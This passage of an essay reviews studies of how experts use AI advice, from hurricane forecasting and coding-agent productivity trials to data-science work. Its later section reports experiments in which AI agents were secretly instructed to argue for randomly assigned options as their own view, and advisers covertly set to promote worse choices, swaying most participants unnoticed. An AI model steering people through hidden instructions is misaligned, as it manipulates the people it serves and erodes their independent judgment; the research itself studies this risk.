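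The forecasters did better than the corrected consensus at most lead times. At three days, for example, the consensus had a track error of 87.4 nautical miles in the Atlantic and 57.3 in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast's error was between those of the consensus and DeepMind in both oceans. This is roughly what you would expect if forecasters had started from the tools they knew and moved part of the way towards the new one. Copying DeepMind would have given them more accurate track forecasts, but nobody could have known that in June 2025.

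By 2026 the forecasters had a season of scores to judge from, and the Center had added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids. The model still predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Lowry reports figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official errors at five days. On wind speed, the model was again about level with the forecasters, and the corrected consensus did best.

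The figures end before Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana.

### The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa

With each forecast, the Center publishes a signed discussion in which the forecaster explains the reasoning. These discussions show how forecasters used the AI before they knew how the storm would turn out. Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was a hard test because the models disagreed about its path, and its strength depended on that path.

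Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), the forecasters put its forecast track between DeepMind's and the corrected consensus. They expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid". The main American global model, the GFS, predicted that the storm would move northeast. That night, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3* (2025), the forecaster Pasch called the GFS forecast an outlier and kept the official track further west. He was right to override the model, because Melissa later hit Jamaica.

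Judgement worked less well in the next morning's forecast. The forecaster, Blake, raised the five-day wind forecast from 85 to 105 mph. He explained in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 4* (2025) that this was still below the model consensus "due to continuity constraints", meaning he didn't want to change the official forecast too much at once. Melissa's winds reached 115 mph more than a day before the five-day mark, so a bigger change would have been better.

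That afternoon, Philippe Papin had to choose between two groups of models. One group showed a tall, upright storm that winds high in the atmosphere would push north or northeast. The other showed a shallower storm that would keep drifting roughly northwest. Satellite images showed Melissa's centre to one side of its thunderstorms, so Papin favoured the models with the weaker storm, as he explains in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025). He could check the models' differing assumptions about the storm against the satellite images, so he didn't need to know which model was better in general. The chest radiologists similarly checked the AI's marks against neighbouring slices of a scan.

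On 23 October, DeepMind's average track jumped from the northeastern side of the model tracks to the southwestern side. Papin moved the official track only slightly, but he followed the AI much further on strength. All 50 of DeepMind's forecasts showed Melissa becoming a major hurricane, and other models also showed it strengthening fast. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), he forecast a Category 4 hurricane, although Melissa was then a ragged tropical storm with 45 mph winds.

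Two days later, about 40 of the 50 forecasts reached Category 5, which starts at 157 mph. Papin wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", and forecast a peak of 155 mph. Six hours later, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), he raised it to 160 mph. He wrote that the share of DeepMind's forecasts showing Category 5 had not changed, but the models' predicted tracks were now closer together, and one of the Center's physics-based hurricane models also showed a Category 5 peak. He also cited a clearer eye on radar and a ring, detected by satellite, that often comes before rapid strengthening.

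Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds that the Center estimated at 185 mph (*Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). A later analysis found that the winds peaked at 190 mph, tying the Atlantic record, and that 95 people died (WeatherNation, *Anniversary*, 2026).

The forecasters' caution on the 25th made a difference of six hours and 5 mph, and Papin pointed out that a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall would do much the same damage. Over the whole storm, the official wind forecasts beat every model, including DeepMind's, at nearly every lead time. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, also report that the official track four days before landfall was only about 13 miles off. They credit the Center with almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, which is slightly generous because the forecast of 160 mph had the winds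 easing to 150 mph, a Category 4 speed, by the early hours of the 28th.

### What forecasters add, and what it costs

Forecasters also contribute steadiness, which average errors don't measure. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the leading models in their comparison. A county deciding whether to evacuate can do little with a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

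For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall than the official forecast. But its early forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast track shifted steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

It is hard to say how much of the 30% gap at five days comes from keeping the official forecast steady. Forecasters may also give DeepMind too little weight, as the dermatologists and the national-security professionals did with the advice they got. One test would be to average each new DeepMind track with the one before it. If the result were as steady as the official forecast and still more accurate, the need for steadiness would do little to justify the gap.

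The case for human adjustment is stronger for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Center scores these forecasts as follows:

Critical success index = correct forecasts of rapid intensification ÷ (correct forecasts + false alarms + missed cases)

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts scored higher on this index than any model available at the time, and predicted more of the cases. Lowry reports that, among models that estimate the chance of rapid intensification, DeepMind's set of forecasts was the best two to three days ahead but performed poorly closer to the event.

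This fits with forecasters having fresher and finer detail about a storm than the models do. Weather centres feed observations into the picture of the atmosphere that such models start from, so Brown may be overstating a little in saying that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure. But those observations can be hours old when a forecaster uses the model's output. The DeepMind forecast that Papin used at 5 p.m. on 23 October, for instance, started from conditions at 8 that morning. The table also shows the forecasters ahead on wind speed in both oceans at 12 hours, the range at which knowing the storm's present state should help most.

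### Storms with few precedents

A model that learns from past weather might do badly on a storm unlike any in its records. The European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025, but its wind speed forecasts were useless because it had learned from coarse data in which hurricanes look weaker than they are. DeepMind avoided this problem by adding the recorded wind speeds of past storms to its training data.

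While Melissa was still a tropical storm, most of DeepMind's forecasts had it reaching Category 5, which is some reassurance. But Category 5 has no upper limit, so this doesn't show that the model predicted winds of 190 mph. For 2026 Google raised the number of forecasts per storm to as many as 1,000, partly in the hope of catching unlikely but dangerous outcomes. Lowry says it isn't yet clear where the extra forecasts will help.

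Forecaster John Cangialosi told CNN (2025) that AI is "an amazing tool" but makes errors like every other approach. Hogsett says that forecasters need to understand why an AI model produced its forecast, which researchers are still working on. He also values having both AI and physics-based models because they make different errors. Physics-based models don't need data from similar past storms, though that doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Lowry notes that the GFS, a physics-based model, had its worst hurricane season in over two decades in 2025, largely because of Melissa. Forecasters' experience is limited in the same way as AI training data, because no forecaster has seen many storms that tie a record.

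### Learning from the scores

Papin said he gave weight to the AI models' tracks on 25 October because they had been the best track guidance of the season so far. He gave a similar reason for staying close to DeepMind on wind speed. Four months earlier, the Center was only starting to evaluate these models. The dermatologists, by contrast, hardly moved towards an AI's advice after researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate. People may be more convinced by watching a model's record build up on their own cases than by being given a figure, although no one has tested this by withholding the scores from some of the forecasters.

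The Center's verification report doesn't break down the official forecast's scores by forecaster or years of experience, so it can't show whether veterans are better than newer colleagues at judging when to follow DeepMind. Researchers could use the signed discussions to match each forecast to a person, but the comparison would be difficult because each forecaster starts from the previous shift's forecast and tries not to move too far from it. Part of any error therefore comes from a colleague's work.

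## Programmers and data scientists checking the work of coding agents

Programmers who use AI soon find out whether their code runs, but not how long the job would have taken without AI. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can compare their own forecast with a model's for the same storm. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects code in many steps, and the resulting work, unlike a single forecast or score, may be right in some places and wrong in others.

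### Sixteen developers on code they knew well

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster on familiar code. They ran the trial for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their 16 participants worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

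Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also choose to work without AI.

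| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers were clearly wrong to believe they had saved a fifth of their time. They were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Years of work had given them feedback on that, but not on how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa.

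Developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down, so their optimism may have helped cause the slowdown. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have accepted a slower pace in return. The quality of the finished code seemed similar with and without AI.

### Accepting part of the work

Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. After rejecting one, they either tried a different prompt or undid the changes and gave up on the AI. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code himself.

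Developers often had more work to do after accepting an output. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and all of them said they had to modify it. More than half often had to make major changes. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how often the AI was right. A developer might accept code with a mistake in it because the mistake is easy to fix, or reject code that works because it doesn't suit the rest of the project.

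Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios don't fit this kind of work, because a programmer who asks an agent to write a function usually has no first answer of their own and no single right answer to compare the function with.

Checking an agent's work also takes much longer than reading a risk score, so a programmer can reject every bad output and still lose time. On average:

Time with the agent = time to prompt and check + (chance the output is usable × time to edit it) + (chance it isn't × time to do the job by hand)

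Suppose prompting and checking take 15 minutes and editing a usable output takes another 20. The table gives the average time for a developer who would need an hour to do the job by hand and for one who knows the code better and would need 40 minutes.

| Time by hand | With an agent whose output is usable half the time | With an agent whose output is usable nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 39 minutes |
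| 40 minutes | 45 minutes | 37 minutes |

The less reliable agent saves the first developer five minutes and slows the second down by five, although both always judge its output correctly. Experienced people work faster by hand, so an agent can save them less time. They might also check the agent's work faster, which this example ignores.

The trial fits this explanation fairly well. AI slowed the developers down more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, because they collected ratings of familiarity for only about half of the tasks. Developers also said AI was most useful when they were doing something new. One, who was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI, though these developers' estimates of AI's effect were unreliable.

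### Knowledge the agent didn't have

The developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line of code had to stay because it handled an unusual case from an older version of the software. The model had no information about that case, and the developer found this sort of context very hard to give it.

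Tacit knowledge is hard to explain, which matters less when a model only gives a score. The neonatal nurses could have overridden a risk estimate without explaining what they had seen. A programmer who wants an agent to do the job properly has to put the relevant knowledge into words or correct the work afterwards. Both take time, and the programmer may not realise that something needs saying until the agent gets it wrong.

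Becker and colleagues list this unwritten knowledge among five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. The evidence for this cause comes mainly from what developers said. Everyone in the trial knew their project well, so it didn't test whether AI would speed up a newcomer to the same code.

### Later tools

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

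These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

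In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. The developers may therefore have had some sense of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much, but these data have the same gaps.

METR has since tried other methods. In one, it collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The estimates implied that staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give agents jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. The person with the largest saving typically ran more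 than two agents at once, and trials that time one task at a time don't capture that well.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found the same gap between speed and value. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

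In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, the experiment can't show how much time AI saves compared with working by hand, but it does show how quickly a measurement made with older tools can go out of date.

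The gains may be large at the companies that build the models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

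### When the checking falls to someone else

When programmers write code faster, their firm may not finish much more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 firms that began using AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, their programmers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

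Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A programmer who accepts an agent's work too readily may save time but give a colleague more work. A trial that times only the programmer would not measure this extra work, though METR's first trial did include the time developers spent making changes after review.

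A survey by the software company Atlassian also suggests that some of the checking has moved to engineering leaders. They said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Such self-reports are weak evidence of the real savings, as METR's first trial showed.

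Stronger models' work still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including two of the strongest available in November 2026, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### An accurate model of nothing

The developers in METR's trial knew the code well enough to see what was wrong with it. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professionals, whose knowledge varied much more, to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company, and they used GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring test that gave applicants several days, but participants had only 30 minutes.

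Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record which employees had left, and were asked to deal with the gap. This was a trap, because without guidance the agent invented a "left" or "stayed" label for each employee from the same columns it then used to predict that label.

Suppose the agent labels everyone who spends more than 25 hours a week in meetings as having left, then gives the model everyone's meeting hours. The model can predict every label correctly by learning the 25-hour rule, even if meetings have nothing to do with why people leave. Data scientists call this mistake label leakage. In Ma and colleagues' own tests, it produced models with an accuracy of about 90% or more, which looks like success to anyone who doesn't check where the labels came from.

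Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanations) with a trained model in it. Eleven of these models had label leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. The 11 models came from four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices who had built one, so expertise made little difference to whether a model had leakage. Expertise mattered more for recognizing the problem, since the only two participants who noticed the leakage or deliberately avoided it were expert data scientists.

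Here "expert" means someone who scored high on a questionnaire about data-science skills. The score combined years of experience with how often people used each skill and how confident they felt, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of skill or confidence.

### More involvement, less finished work

The experts who stayed closely involved explored the data first, gave the agent one part of the job at a time, questioned its assumptions and told it to change its method, rather than waiting for a finished notebook and then deciding whether to accept it. One started with a simple model so that he could follow what it was doing before adding anything more complicated. At each of these steps, the experts accepted some of the agent's work and overrode some of it, often before the agent had built on a bad choice.

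Ma and colleagues scored each notebook on whether it contained everything the task required (completeness) and whether its reasoning was sound (validity).

| What participants did | Number of people | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | | | |
| Pasted in the instructions | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |
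| **Reviewing** | | | |
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised the work and redirected the agent | 4 | 16% | 62% |

All four people who criticised and redirected the work were experts. The groups are tiny and their results differ only modestly in validity, so the table is stronger evidence that close involvement slows people down than that it makes the result more valid.

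The researchers also asked participants afterwards how their model worked. People who had kept more of the decisions for themselves understood more (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less (−0.59). One designer sent only two prompts, first giving the instructions and then asking whether the notebook met all the requirements. The notebook was complete, but he scored zero for understanding. An expert data scientist got full marks for understanding with a notebook that was only 12.5% complete.

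The time limit explains much of this trade-off. An agent can write a long analysis in minutes, but a person needs time to work out what each part does, and half an hour isn't enough to do that and finish the task. If the careful experts had been given several days, as the applicants were, they might have finished too. Understanding the analysis could also save time later, when somebody has to fix or extend it, but the study didn't follow anyone that far.

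Involvement may not fully explain the better understanding. Nobody assigned people to be more or less involved, and those who already knew data science would find it easier to question the agent and to explain the result. But expertise didn't help people who left everything to the agent. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

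Reading more carefully wasn't enough for novices to catch the agent's mistakes. Two designers kept reading what the agent wrote, one of them mostly line by line, but both ended with a validity score of 38%. Another novice had agents criticise one another's work, but the agents didn't catch the leakage. Confidence wasn't a useful guide to quality either, since people who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their notebooks but didn't produce better ones.

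One expert worried that starting from the agent's work had drawn him away from his own ideas. Another experiment tests this risk with analysts whose AI agent argued for a randomly chosen option. Ma and colleagues' participants also had trouble judging a finished analysis without AI. In a separate exercise, they reviewed a notebook with several planted mistakes. Most caught errors that were visible in the text, such as a decision to leave out employees who didn't use the product under study. But the notebook also reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, and then discussed what a negative relationship would mean. None of the 20 participants pointed out that there was no relationship to explain.

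## Analysts whose AI agent argued for a randomly chosen option

Ma and colleagues found that experts more often scrutinised an agent's work, which can expose a mistake such as label leakage. But an analysis also involves choices on which competent people disagree, such as how to measure a result or which cases to count. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that tested how far an AI agent can sway experts on such choices.

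Over-reliance and under-reliance can't be measured when two options are equally defensible, because both require a right answer. The researchers instead flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. If the agent has no influence, analysts will agree with it half the time, even if they all prefer the same option, because the coin is equally likely to pick either one. Agreement well above 50% therefore means the agent is changing what people choose.

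### Choosing a measure of productivity

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing caused another. All of them could program in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Nine in ten rated themselves proficient or expert.

Each participant played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The decision depended on whether the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had data on the farms and worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

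The board hadn't defined productivity. An analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs, which accounts for farms spending more on things like fertiliser. Suppose the service raised yields per hectare by 6% and costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar would rise by only about 2% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.02), so the service would pass the board's test on the first measure but fail it on the second.

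Each analyst's agent had hidden instructions to favour a particular measure. When the analysis reached the choice of measure, the agent had to bring up this preference as its own view and make the strongest case the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

One analyst would therefore get a reasoned recommendation to use yield per hectare, while another with the same data would get one for yield per dollar. Both could accept the recommendation, ask about the alternative or tell the agent to do something else, but neither knew that a coin flip had chosen it. The same thing happened at three more analytical decisions and at the final recommendation to the board.

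### How often they followed the agent

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. 新智元 gives the figure for each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | The same for every farm, or more for farms that produce more | 90% |
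| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Farms to assess | Only those that enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

The researchers also calculated:

Effect of the agent's preference = share who chose an option when the agent favoured it − share who chose it when the agent favoured the other one

With agreement at 86%, the difference is about 72 percentage points (86 − 14), with a confidence interval from 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then in about 72 decisions out of 100 the analyst would have chosen whichever option the coin assigned to the agent. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent agreed by chance in half of them.

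In 38 decisions, the analyst took a side before the agent did. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. A coin flip decided which side the agent argued for, so it would have disagreed in only about half of these decisions. That makes the 60% a rough figure, but the difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance.

Tamkin describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then argued against two of the analyst's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." The analyst gave way despite having decided before seeing the advice, which may help people keep an independent view. It's unclear from the reply whether the arguments were convincing or the analyst just wanted to move on, and Herdağdelen and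 colleagues leave both possibilities open for the participants in general.

### The recommendation to the board

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it argued for extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it argued against. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that could be chance. According to 新智元, the researchers think there was little left to argue about by this stage, because an analyst with an estimate only had to compare it with the board's threshold.

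But each of the earlier decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's four randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore shift the conclusion by arguing about how to weight the farms, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

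This last result is less secure than the 86%, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that was not in the researchers' registered plan. Researchers register a plan so that they can't choose an analysis after seeing which one gives a striking result. In this study, they registered it only after the first 17 participants had begun, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, which a different choice of analysis would be unlikely to remove, but it matters more for the results near the threshold of statistical significance.

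### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

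None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. They rated their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and the rest averaged 73.

The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone convinced by an argument can honestly give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. The 15% figure therefore does not show that the other 85% were unaware of the agent's influence. But their explanations would be little help in finding out how much the AI had influenced their choices. If the agent had argued for the other option, many of the same people would presumably have defended that one. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that people's answers about how much they relied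 on AI also give an incomplete picture of its influence.

The analysts also could not see the effect themselves, because each used only one version of the agent. The influence became visible only when the researchers compared analysts whose agents had argued for different options.

People can find an AI adviser helpful even when its advice is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and more than three-quarters of the people who consulted them still called them helpful. The participants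 were not experts working in their own field, but their choices included a better option, which the analysts' choices did not.

### Experience, self-rated expertise and trust

The analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). These characteristics may still have made some difference, since a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest effect.

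The overall average of 86% limits how large the effect of experience could have been. Just under a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis. Even if all of them followed the agent every time, the more experienced analysts would still have had to follow it about 79% of the time to produce that average. More than two years of experience therefore can't have made most people independent of the agent, though ten or twenty years might have a larger effect than three.

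The dermatologists did nearly the opposite, mostly keeping their own answers. They had recorded those answers before seeing the AI's advice, which was a rating without an argument. Each photograph also had a correct diagnosis, and they could believe they had seen it for themselves. The analysts usually had no answer yet, and the agent gave them reasons as well as a recommendation. The agent was also doing the work, so agreeing was the quickest way to continue. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but together they suggest that experienced people don't have a fixed tendency to resist AI.

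### Why experience may not help here

In the medical experiments, experience seems to have helped clinicians mainly by letting them see that a suggestion didn't fit the case. But neither yield per hectare nor yield per dollar is a mistake, so an analyst who checks the agent's choice for errors won't find any. KIberblick likewise notes that colleagues who review work only for errors will miss this kind of influence.

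The way experts normally choose may make it easier for an agent to sway them. Klein's fire commanders took the first plan they thought would work, without comparing it with others. An analyst who treats the agent's suggestion the same way will accept it, because it works. The analyst would also have accepted the other option if it had come first, so whoever makes the first suggestion determines the choice.

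In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

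Seeing an AI's answer may also discourage people from considering whether they know enough to choose. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined, whether they had asked for it or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The participants weren't selected as experts and the questions had right answers, so the comparison with the analysts is only suggestive.

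The analysts knew their statistical methods but were new to farming. Knowledge of farming might have given them a reason to disagree. Someone who had worked with a real cooperative for years might know that its members had plenty of land but very little cash, and so insist on yield per dollar. The fictional cooperative had no history from which anyone could have learned such private information. So the trial can't show how people with long experience of the subject would respond.

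Such knowledge does seem to help when an agent's work can pass or fail a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), researchers used a model to rate people's expertise at their task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions with apparent novices ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For people with intermediate expertise or more, the figure was 28% to 33%. But analysts can't run a test to find out whether a board ought to care more about land or money.

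The same analysis of sessions found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take. A model read the conversations and assigned each decision to the person or the agent. The trial gives a reason to be cautious about such counts, because an analyst's approval of yield per hectare may look like a human decision even if the analyst would have approved yield per dollar just as readily.

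### When following is reasonable

The analysts' choices are easy to defend because both options were acceptable, the agent's arguments were honest, and changing your mind after a good argument is normally a sign of sound judgement. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by taking a sensible suggestion, and can spend the time saved checking the code. In most studies of advice, people do worse than they could because they give it too little weight.

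Serious errors were also less common in the analyses done with AI. Eleven other analysts did the same task without the agent, and reviewers who didn't know who had used AI judged both sets of work. They found serious errors of method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI and in 3 of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin flips, because the 11 had chosen to work without AI and may have differed from the others in skill or approach. Still, it is plausible that the agent prevented coding mistakes while also settling most of the choices that had no right answer. Someone who measured only errors would miss its effect on those choices.

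The defence works better for a single choice than for the whole analysis. The board would probably want to know that its decision about the service depended on whether large farms counted for more than small ones, but an analyst who had barely considered the weighting might not think to mention it. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner, who writes about data science, wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions.

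### An agent without instructions

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. The 86% figure may overstate how often analysts defer in practice, because most agents at work have no hidden orders to take sides and might describe both options or argue less firmly for one. The figure also comes from a single task with made-up data, and analysts may push back more when they know the client or will have to defend the result.

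But an agent with no assigned preferences isn't neutral. When the researchers ran the task with one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. With two options for each of the five decisions, random choice would produce any particular combination only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

In the trial, a coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent argued for, so the analysts' conclusions varied. Analysts who all followed an ordinary agent would tend to reach the same conclusion. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus if many teams use a model with the same default preferences. A board might hire a second analyst to check the first one's work and take their agreement as confirmation, even though both had accepted the same suggestions from the same agent.

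## What changes how experienced people use a model's advice

The trial required the analysts to work with an agent, but many professionals can choose whether to consult AI. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about that choice. Four things influenced it: their background, what they thought of the model, what might happen to them if the model was wrong, and how it might affect others, such as patients or clients.

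Professional experience mostly gave people a reason to put their own judgement first. Doctors and lawyers tended to think they knew things about a patient or a case that a model would miss. One lawyer thought AI was very useful for searching case files, but also saw value in being the associate who had read every document, because a lawyer sometimes notices a relevant one the software misses. Journalists, who often write about unfamiliar subjects, were keener on such tools. The programmers in METR's first trial likewise said AI helped most when they were doing something new.

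Responsibility mattered too, as it did to the veterans in the Indian IT department. One interviewee from medicine didn't want an algorithm telling doctors what to do unless it also took over their liability.

The interviews can't show how much difference experience makes, because 14 of the 16 people had at least ten years' experience and none were real newcomers. Five were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Yu and Talwalkar also asked about the choice to consult AI, which is separate from the choice to accept or override its output. Most experiments on overrides don't include doctors who never open the tool.

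### When people with AI beat both

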